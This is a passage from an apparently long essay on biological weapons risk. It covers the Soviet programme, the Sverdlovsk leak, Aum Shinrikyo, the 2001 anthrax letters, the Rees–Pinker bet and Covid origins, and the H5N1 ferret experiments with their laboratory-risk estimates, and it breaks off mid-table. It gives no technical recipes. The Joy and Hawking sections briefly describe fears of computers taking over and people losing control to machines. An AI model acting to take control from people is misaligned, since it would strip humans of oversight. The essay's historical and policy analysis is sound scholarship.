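The United States may have fed that belief. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet effort, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Inspections might have exposed Soviet cheating and also reassured Soviet leaders that the Americans had stopped.

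Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the Soviet programme, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Chyba and Greninger put the workforce in the tens of thousands. A 2002 essay in the British magazine Prospect puts the civilian side alone at 70,000 or more, at the high end of published estimates. For comparison, Fort Detrick employed about 3,400 people at the end of the Second World War. Outsiders can't check the Soviet figures because the official files are still secret.

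Despite its size, the programme stayed hidden for nearly two decades because drug and vaccine factories made good cover and the secrecy extended to the staff. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about decisions at the top. Western intelligence agencies did not grasp the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention, but under Vladimir Putin Russian officials have gone back to calling it purely defensive. Most of what historians know comes from civilian scientists' memories, so the account is probably more reliable on daily work than on the generals' intentions.

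Some Soviet generals apparently did not share the American fear of contagion. Chyba and Greninger mention multiple reports that the programme turned smallpox into a weapon, although the disease spreads easily and could have reached Soviet cities. If the reports are right, the danger of infecting one's own people does not restrain every government.

The largest germ weapons programmes so far have belonged to the world's two strongest countries, although Lederberg had expected such weapons to appeal mainly to the weak. Iraq, a much weaker state, also ran a programme, which it largely hid until UN inspectors and defectors revealed the details after the 1991 Gulf War.

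### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the tainted-meat explanation, and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and three colleagues who heard them found the explanation plausible, but wanted more evidence.

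Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' autopsy notes, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate relatives (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

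The investigators worked out where patients had been during the first week of April. About nine in ten of the patients they could place had lived or worked in a narrow zone, some 4 kilometres long, that began at the military laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, two days before the first known patient fell ill, and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Tainted meat could not easily explain this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

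They documented 66 deaths. They started with a list of 68, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. They also found 11 survivors. The toll may be slightly too low because they conducted no interviews inside the laboratory's compound. Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted a military cause.

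Anthrax does not spread from person to person, which is probably why the deaths stopped in the dozens. In an earlier Soviet accident, in 1937, a scientist at a military institute caught plague, which does spread between people, while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow before he felt ill and infected two other people. All three died, but Zilinskas credits the local health authorities with acting fast enough to stop the disease from spreading further. A contagious microbe can therefore cause a smaller disaster than one that is not contagious, but this cannot be relied on.

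The accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed about thirteen times as many people as all the bioterrorist attacks in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's count for 1972 to 2014.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The best-known attempt by a private group to develop biological weapons was made by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. Aum seemed well equipped for the task. US Senate investigators reported in 1995 that it claimed tens of thousands of followers, most of them in Russia, and around a billion dollars in assets, though both figures may be inflated. Some of its members had scientific training, and its leaders were willing to commit mass murder.

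In 1993 Aum tried to infect people in central Tokyo with anthrax, but killed nobody. It had obtained a generally harmless strain, and according to Chyba and Greninger it never mastered how to spread the disease. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than Asahara wanted. Meselson observed in 2000 that the wave of imitators many had feared after the subway attack had not come. Americans had instead seen a rash of hoaxes and a few minor crimes.

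The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Meselson rightly called the scale of the attack "minuscule" beside the superpowers' preparations for biological war across whole continents, but the letters matter because of who may have sent them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the Army at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before standing trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a government expert on anthrax carried out the deadliest bioterrorist attack in American history.

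### Is skill the real barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is one of the three researchers who have argued most fully that germ weapons are much harder to make than the alarming forecasts assume. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she studied the Soviet, American, Iraqi and Japanese cases and interviewed former weapons scientists. She found that success depended on tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work side by side, and on managers who kept teams together and let them talk. One Soviet plant needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon developed at another site, even with the documents and help from people who had done the original work.

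Secrecy makes these problems worse. A hidden programme cannot recruit openly, ask outside experts for advice or let its departments share findings. The compartments that hid Soviet work from Western spies also prevented Soviet scientists from learning from one another. A sect that chooses its scientists for loyalty has an even harder time. On this account, Aum's failure was typical, and more money would have done little to prevent it.

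Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticised the idea that new technology steadily removes the need for skill. Vogel re-examined the work of researchers in New York State, who had caused much alarm in 2002 by announcing that they had built a poliovirus from chemicals anyone could buy. She asked them how they had done it and learned that part of the work depended on manual skill and judgement that the published paper did not convey.

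In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), Leitenberg accused American officials and experts of exaggerating the danger and thought this might be harmful. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote in a memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Meselson, who has long held a similar view, told Statecraft that the best policy is to keep quiet, since a warning may give someone the idea. If so, claiming that biological weapons are easy to make may be an information hazard, whether or not the claim is accurate.

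But Meselson disagrees with the sceptics about the main obstacle. He thinks it is the decision to have the weapons, and that once a government has made it, crude ones are "not that difficult". This is slightly at odds with his remark in 2001 that the size of Fort Detrick contradicted the view that such weapons are easy to develop, though the two statements are compatible if he meant crude weapons in the first and weapons fit for a modern army in the second. If the main obstacle is intention, norms and silence are the best defence and new technology changes little. If it is skill, then anything that supplies skill is dangerous, including AI if it proves able to do so.

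One reply to the sceptics comes from the Prospect essay, which argues that anyone who thinks biological weapons are impractical "must know something" that the Soviet Union overlooked, because the Soviets made them in quantity with the crude methods of the 1970s. This refutes the claim that nobody can make such weapons, but it is a poor answer to the sceptics, who say that a programme needs the people, time and stability that a state can provide. The essay admits this and relies instead on the spread of training and equipment since then.

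That second argument is stronger. Chyba and Greninger point out that the poliovirus project took three years, while another American team made a virus of similar size in two weeks in 2003. Vogel would answer that both teams were experts. Even so, an expert who can do in two weeks what used to take three years has many more chances to get it right, and methods that only specialists can use today may later be routine for students. The sceptics have good evidence about what small groups could do in the 1990s, but less about what they could do in the 2030s.

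The number of failures is also small. If five groups had each made a serious attempt with a one in four chance of success, all five would fail about 24% of the time. Five failures would therefore be some evidence that the odds of success are low, but would not show that they are negligible. Aum's failure is particularly narrow evidence, because anthrax is not contagious and the sect had the wrong strain.

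The sceptical case is weakest on trained insiders. A scientist at a well-run laboratory already has everything that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a terrorist lacks, including experience, colleagues to consult and a legitimate reason to be there. If Ivins sent the letters, he had all of this. The five deaths are weak evidence of how many people such a person could kill, because the sender seems not to have been trying to kill as many as possible. Some of the letters announced the anthrax or advised the reader to take penicillin.

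Very few scientists want to commit mass murder, as sceptics can fairly say, but far more people have the relevant training than in the 1970s. In October 2001, the month the first victim of the anthrax letters died, Congress passed a law requiring background checks for scientists who work with the most dangerous microbes. Such checks can catch a criminal record or a false name, but they are less likely to catch a respected researcher with decades of service, such as Ivins.

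## The warnings of Joy, Hawking and Rees, and the bet with Pinker

The sceptics' best evidence came from people who had tried to make biological weapons and struggled. Around the turn of the century, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees asked instead how many people might soon be able to try. All three thought that a power once confined to governments was passing to individuals, and that somebody would eventually misuse it or make a terrible mistake. Rees made a public bet that this would happen, and the result came to depend on the origin of Covid-19.

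### Joy and technologies that copy themselves

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, and had helped create the Java programming language. In the autumn of 1998 he got into a conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with robots, and came away alarmed. Joy (2000) explained his alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000.

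Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Nuclear bombs required rare materials and closely guarded information, and even chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither big plants nor scarce materials, so "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them. Unlike bombs, they could also copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared it would empower "extreme individuals".

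Joy's concern about genetic engineering was fairly narrow. He feared that an army, a terrorist or an accident might produce a "White Plague", a name he took from Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a new disease. Joy compared him to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured one of Joy's friends. He wrote that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

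Kaczynski is better evidence than the novel. His case shows that a highly trained person can work alone, hate industrial society enough to kill for it, and stay free for many years. But he picked his victims, which he could not have done with a contagious disease. The studies of former weapons programmes also cast doubt on the idea that "knowledge alone" is enough, because much of the necessary skill was tacit. Joy came from software, where someone who knows how to do something can usually do it.

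Joy feared robots for a different reason. The passage that first unsettled him, written by Kaczynski and quoted by Kurzweil, described people who hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually they depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. This could happen without an extreme individual or a laboratory accident. It resembles a slow loss of control, and Joy's point about small groups and cheap equipment does little to support this fear.

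Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a "shining example". The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because American forces had little use for those weapons and the Soviet Union built up its own programme anyway. Relinquishing parts of genetics could also mean relinquishing medicines. Joy acknowledged the commercial pressure and said that enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale.

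Joy rejected defensive "shields" because he thought they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threats. That seems too sweeping for biology, where vaccines and outbreak detection systems protect people without creating a comparable danger.

In 2000, Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", which could manufacture almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which seems much more plausible now than it did then.

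### Hawking's warnings about viruses and computers

Hawking's best-known remark on the subject dates from October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks and during the anthrax scare. Highfield (2001), in *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking*, reported from Hawking's interview with the Daily Telegraph that a "doomsday virus" was likely to wipe out humanity before the end of the millennium unless people settled in space. "In the long term, I am more worried about biology," Hawking said, according to Cropley (2001), in *Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking*. His reason, which resembled Joy's, was that a small laboratory can do genetic engineering and nobody can regulate every laboratory in the world.

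Hawking's quoted words support a weaker claim than the headline version. He said he did not expect humanity to last another thousand years on a single planet, because too many accidents could happen there. He said separately that biology worried him more than nuclear weapons in the long run. In the version in the Mail & Guardian's *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (2001), he also said that nuclear weapons did threaten human survival. One expert on doomsday scenarios told Space.com that even the thousand-year forecast was "fatalistic and highly unlikely".

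Only weeks before, Hawking had warned about computers. The German magazine Focus asked him whether intelligent robots or genetically improved humans were more likely to succeed mankind. He answered that there was "a real danger" that computers would become intelligent and take over. He noted that computers doubled their speed every 18 months, while a change to human genes would take about 18 years to show effects.

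Several newspapers reported that Hawking wanted people to alter their DNA to keep ahead of the machines. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained his original words, in which he instead called for direct connections between brains and computers. In October The Register's *Stephen Hawking predicts bio-engineering catastrophe* made fun of him for fearing the science he had just promoted. But someone can consistently favour improving human genes and dread a man-made virus.

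Hawking's later warnings were mostly about AI. In December 2014 he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He repeated his comparison of 18 months with 18 years almost word for word in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

The record doesn't show that Hawking changed his mind about which danger was worse. In 2001 he compared the danger of biology with that of nuclear weapons, not AI. He made his 2014 remark in response to a question about the system that helped him communicate, which used a simple form of AI. The BBC's *Hawking* reports that when an audience asked him about the future in 2016, he named nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. He seems to have held several fears at once and mentioned whichever was relevant to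 the question.

### Physicists and microbiologists

The physicist Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, shared Hawking's concern. Three days after the Telegraph interview appeared, he lectured in Pisa on the dangers facing humanity. In *Enrico Fermi and Ethical Problems*, Garwin (2001) ranked biological weapons with nuclear weapons as the most serious of these dangers, especially in the hands of terrorists.

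Specialists in disease and biological defence were generally less alarmed. In May 2001, most of the specialists a science journalist consulted thought that the hype about engineered weapons outweighed the threat, and that conventional biological agents deserved more attention. The Dutch virologist Albert Osterhaus thought the worst imaginable scenario was probably "not a very realistic" one. Paul Ewald, an American expert on the evolution of disease, doubted that anyone could make a microbe that had all the properties an attacker would want and still spread predictably. He pointed out that such properties often work against each other in nature, and that microbes tend to lose traits that don't help them survive.

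The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Hawking had said "in the long term", while the specialists were judging what people could do in 2001. The specialists expected the threat to grow as the technology developed, and Meselson thought it was time for biologists to ask how to prevent misuse.

The specialists also gave their view before the anthrax letters were sent. The letters made the threat of biological attack more vivid, but they provided no evidence about engineered epidemics, so they are little reason to discount that view.

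### Rees and the single fanatic

Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, developed the argument furthest. In *2001 : What Now?*, written soon after September 11, Rees (2001) said that the potential impact of biological advances terrified him most. He warned that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to cause widespread epidemics, and that one fanatic, one person with the mindset of those who write computer viruses, or even one merely incompetent person would be enough to start one. He expected regulation to work no better than the drug laws, and thought a single violation could bring disaster.

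He expanded on this in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). A news report quoted on the book-review site Brothers Judd lists his main threats as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, rogue machines and genetic changes to human character. According to the same report, Rees thought the odds of an apocalyptic disaster had risen from about 20% a century earlier to about 50%.

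In the book, Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. This is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, because civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. He also did not reach the number by adding up separate risks. In a talk that appears in Edge's *In the Matrix*, he put the chance of a catastrophic setback at perhaps 50% from the nuclear threat alone. If that were right, adding engineered viruses and rogue machines would make the total higher. The figure is best read as a statement of how worried he was, and it provides no ranking of biology against AI.

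Rees's comparisons with computer viruses and drug laws are not very close. Most people who wrote computer viruses were vandals or thieves who would not have killed anyone, and the viruses could not make them ill. Drug laws fail largely because millions of customers pay people to break them, but hardly anyone would pay someone to start an epidemic. Still, Rees could reply that stopping 99% of the drug trade would be a triumph, while stopping 99% of attempts to start a pandemic might not be enough.

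The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found few remedies in the book beyond a call to narrow the gap between rich and poor and a suggestion that people prepare for the kind of surveillance previously found only in police states.

### The arithmetic of many hands

A short formula captures the reasoning that Joy, Hawking and Rees shared. Suppose N people are able to start a catastrophic epidemic, and each has the same chance, q, of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − q. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − q multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

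yearly risk = 1 − (1 − q)^N

| People able to do it (N) | Yearly risk if q is 1 in a million | Yearly risk if q is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |

The risk at first rises in proportion to the number of people, then levels off because no probability can exceed 100%. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of success a year, there would be one success a year on average, but some years would have two or more and about 37% of years would have none.

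Rees's "thousands or even millions" therefore implies anything from a small risk to a near certainty. Esvelt's forecast that tens of thousands of people would have the necessary information falls in the middle, assuming that all of them could act on it and that q is one in a million. Even the lower risks add up over time, since a risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. Hawking made the same point in 2016, when he told the BBC's audience that a low yearly chance of disaster becomes a near certainty over thousands of years.

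It is doubtful that q would stay fixed as N grows, because the first 10,000 people able to do something difficult are experts, and those who follow are likely to be less skilled. Suppose that 10,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, and that new technology then adds 990,000 novices who each have a chance of one in 100 million. The number of people rises a hundredfold, but the yearly risk only doubles, from 1% to 2%. Applying the experts' figure to everyone would give 63%.

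The newcomers could also be more dangerous than the experts. A scientific career takes years, gives a person something to lose, and surrounds them with colleagues who may notice odd behaviour. Technology that lets people skip the career also removes these checks. Anyone who acquires the ability specifically to do harm is also a worse risk than the average biologist.

We can't tell from the size of N which effect is larger, because N measures only ability, not intention. Leitenberg made a similar complaint about American officials. He thought their scenarios of a devastating attack were assessments of vulnerability that weren't based on any specific, validated threat.

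Technology can change q for the experts too. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses, and calls for layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become a proven danger. If AI made ten times as many people capable and made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, an annual risk of 1% would rise to 63%. Better vaccines, surveillance and controls on suppliers would lower q, so multiplying today's q by a future N assumes that defences will not improve.

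A subtler problem with treating the people as independent is that whether a small group can start a catastrophic epidemic at all depends partly on facts about biology that are the same for everyone. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is practically impossible, so that q is zero, and a 10% chance that q is one in 100,000. The average q is still one in a million. But with a million trained people, the risk this year is about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that they all fail.

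The lack of such an epidemic so far also rules out the most alarming combination, at least for the past. If a million people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an epidemic, the probability of five years in a row without one would have been less than 1%. This offers little reassurance about the future, because both the number of people and the chance for each may change.

For accidents, N is the number of people who handle dangerous microbes. It is much smaller than the number who could learn to, but accidents don't require murderous intent, so the rarity of such intent doesn't reduce the risk. The formula also suits some AI risks better than others. When a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, each new user is another possible attacker. The risk of losing control of an AI depends much more on what a few developers build, so counting people is of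 little help in estimating it.

### The terms of the bet

Rees first offered his wager in 2002. The Independent's reviewer described it as a $1,000 bet that engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. It appeared on Long Bets, a website for public wagers on long-range predictions. Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that winnings must go to charity, which keeps the site legal in the United States.

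Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", occurring "within a six-month period starting no later than Dec 31 2020". Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist whose books document long declines in violence, poverty and disease, accepted the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400. The two men later explained their positions in a joint article for the New Statesman, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

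In the bet, "casualties" was meant to include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died. The six-month period only had to begin by the end of 2020, so deaths in early 2021 could count. Rees used "bioerror" to mean something that had the same effect as a terrorist attack and happened by accident, so a laboratory leak would qualify but a natural pandemic would not. The wording did not require an engineered microbe, so the escape of an unaltered virus from a freezer would apparently also have won Rees the bet.

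Pinker also got better odds by waiting until 2017. In 2002, a yearly chance of just under 4% of a qualifying event would have given Rees even odds of winning by the end of 2020. By 2017, with at most four years left, Rees needed a yearly chance of about 16% for the same odds. He said he fervently hoped to lose.

Pinker gave several reasons for expecting to win. People overestimate the risk of disasters they can easily picture, and they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. Past doomsday predictions had often failed, such as the one that the "millennium bug" would cripple computers in 2000. The past biological attacks and accidents he listed had also caused far fewer than a million casualties. They included the anthrax letters, the Sverdlovsk leak and an attack by an American cult that made 751 people ill without killing any.

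The historical comparison is strong evidence against an attack in any particular year, but weaker evidence that one is impossible. Natural diseases have killed millions of people many times, so a microbe that could kill a million would not be new, although there was no precedent for people releasing one.

Pinker's best argument was that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to carry it out. This splits q in the formula into several factors. Suppose one trained person in 100,000 wants to kill indiscriminately, one in ten of those makes a serious attempt in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Then q is one in ten million, and a million trained people produce a yearly risk of about 10%. These numbers are invented, and Pinker would no doubt choose lower ones, but they show that these factors can greatly reduce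 the risk and still leave a frightening amount.

Rees thought Pinker's trends were real but could create false confidence. He compared them to financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of steady gains. Rare extreme events account for most of the danger, and greater scientific power and a more connected world have made the worst of them larger. Pinker accepted that catastrophes are not astronomically unlikely. In their article the two agreed that complex plots by lone geniuses usually fail, but Rees added that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

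### Covid-19 and the choice of judges

Covid-19 easily caused enough casualties to meet the terms of the bet. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* (2024), the science writer Matt Ridley, who knows both men, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. So the bet depended on whether the virus had spread naturally from animals or escaped during research. The outbreak began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a wildlife trade and a leading coronavirus research institute.

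When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought the evidence was good enough, so they agreed at once to wait. By June they wrote that the consensus had "unravelled" and that, given China's secrecy, the bet might never be settled.

The case for a natural origin rests largely on where people first fell ill. Rasmussen Retorts' *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* points out that early cases and excess deaths clustered around the Huanan market, on the north side of the Yangtze, then spread outwards. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is about 10 miles away on the south side. Doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked harder there, but this explains the deaths less convincingly. An infected person may still have carried the virus to the crowded market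 from somewhere else.

On the other side, Ridley stresses that nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and that scientists at the Wuhan institute had taken part in a plan for risky experiments on related viruses. The plan shows that some researchers were interested in such experiments, but not that anyone did them or that a virus escaped. The failure to find an infected animal is also weaker evidence than it might be, because the authorities closed and cleaned the market early.

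In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), superforecasters surveyed between December 2023 and February 2024 put the chance that Covid had a natural origin at about 74% and the chance that it came from a research accident at about 25%. They gave the remaining 1% to all other explanations, including deliberate release.

Official bodies have reached conflicting conclusions about the origin of Covid-19. By 2023 the FBI and the US Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural one, most of them with low confidence. A congressional subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the most likely explanation. The CIA also favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence, and the White House endorsed the laboratory theory that April.

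According to a World Health Organization (WHO) announcement quoted on the prediction-market page *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, a WHO advisory panel of 27 experts published its report on 27 June 2025. The panel found that the available evidence favoured a spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one.

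By then Rees and Pinker had stopped waiting for an answer. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that scientists should keep revising their opinions as evidence comes in, but a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline. They had not set a careful test in 2017 because neither had foreseen such an ambiguous event. In 2022 they adopted one from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory.

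None of them did. The matching question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim …* (2020), resolved "No", so Pinker won under the agreed test. It seems no settlement was formally announced. By then, though, Pinker himself thought a laboratory leak was probably to blame. He told Ridley that he would put the chance at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds favoured a leak. Rees added that he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

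Ridley complained that the test almost guaranteed the result, because most of the listed agencies had no intention of taking a position. The Chinese agency was very unlikely to accuse its own country's laboratory, and another body, Public Health England, no longer existed. The choice of judges mattered a great deal. Rees would have won with the FBI and the Department of Energy if the test had required any two American intelligence agencies, but he would have lost if it had required a majority of them. Another Metaculus question, *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support …* (2021), also resolved "No".

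Even a proven leak from the Wuhan institute would have confirmed only part of what Rees feared. It would have shown that a research accident can kill millions of people. But the institute is a state institution with trained staff, and its work would have been possible without dangerous skills spreading to the public. A leak there would not have shown that a fanatic working alone, the threat that had frightened Rees most in 2001, could cause such a disaster.

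## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and the odds of a laboratory-made pandemic

In 2001, Australian scientists reported an altered mousepox virus that could kill every mouse it infected and overcome a vaccine. Biologists began to argue about whether anyone should publish such results, but the argument stayed fairly theoretical until two teams altered a virus that infects people.

H5N1, a type of bird flu, killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Virologists disagreed about whether it would ever spread easily among people. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately studied what might allow it to spread among mammals. Both produced altered viruses that spread through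 the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

### The board changes its mind

In 2011 Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the American government. As *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out, there was no precedent for holding back the results of publicly funded research at that stage for fear of misuse.

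In December the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its chairman, Paul Keim, said he couldn't think of another disease-causing organism "as scary as this one". Fouchier had called the virus he made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause lasted a year. That was longer than the pause on gene splicing before Asilomar, but the flu researchers defended the safety of their work throughout and decided for themselves when to resume.

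In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. After considering revised versions of both papers, it voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared that May and June. Fouchier had meanwhile explained that his virus spread less readily than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, complained that the original paper had led him to believe those ferrets had died.

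The board was in a weak position from the start. It had to judge the danger largely from the scientists' own account, which changed. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. Nobody had a system for giving withheld details to the health officials who might need them while keeping them from everyone else.

### What the experiments were for

Supporters of the research wanted early warning. If scientists knew which genetic changes help bird flu spread among mammals, health officials could look for those changes in samples from birds and patients, and decide which vaccines to prepare. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) say they sent teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in viruses there. The experiments also showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which some specialists had doubted.

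The board had worried mainly that the published details would help someone build a weapon, but many epidemiologists thought an accident was more likely, because accidents had happened with other viruses. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and three outbreaks of SARS, a coronavirus disease, linked to laboratories in Asia in 2003 and 2004. Few people died, but the incidents show that viruses can escape from well-equipped laboratories.

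The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch became the best-known critic of the experiments. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a statement of medical ethics that allows researchers to put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and there is no safer way to get them. The code was written for people who take part in experiments, but it seems reasonable to extend it to the victims of a pandemic, who would not even have volunteered.

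Lipsitch also doubted the benefits. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu virus before its pandemic began, so there was no evidence that lists of worrying mutations improved predictions. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one mutation that officials treated as a warning sign. Some governments were also stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments. Supporters could argue that basic research often has unforeseen benefits, but this is equally true of safer research that the same money could have funded.

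### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to replace these general arguments with numbers. They offered their calculation as an illustration of how a proper assessment might work. It has four steps:

1. **Infection.** American records for 2004 to 2010 contained four infections of workers in high-containment laboratories, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. (Ten laboratories working for one year make ten laboratory-years.) Dividing 4 by 2,044 gives a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
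2. **Spread.** In a computer simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, an infected worker had roughly a 10% to 20% chance of starting an outbreak that escaped control. Simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying this wider range by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
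3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. The new virus might kill anywhere from 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths.
4. **Expected deaths.** Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths for the third step. The lower number looks like a mistake, since their expected toll of 2,000 follows from 17 million deaths, not 2 million.

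At the low end of the estimate, a laboratory would work for 10,000 years on average before it caused a pandemic. But 14 laboratories were doing this work in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening*. If the estimate applied to all of them, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%.

The estimate has weaknesses, most of which Lipsitch and Inglesby listed themselves. It may be too high, because flu laboratories often take more precautions than the average high-containment laboratory, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories with other levels of containment, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was, and laboratories in some other countries may be less careful than American ones.

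### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier answered that an average across all kinds of laboratories was meaningless for his own. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that an infection in his facility would spread beyond the infected worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

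He started from the same American records, but counted people with access to the laboratories instead of the laboratories themselves, and noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He then reduced the risk once for each safeguard. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, disputed nearly every reduction:

| Input | Fouchier | Lipsitch and Inglesby |
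|---|---|---|
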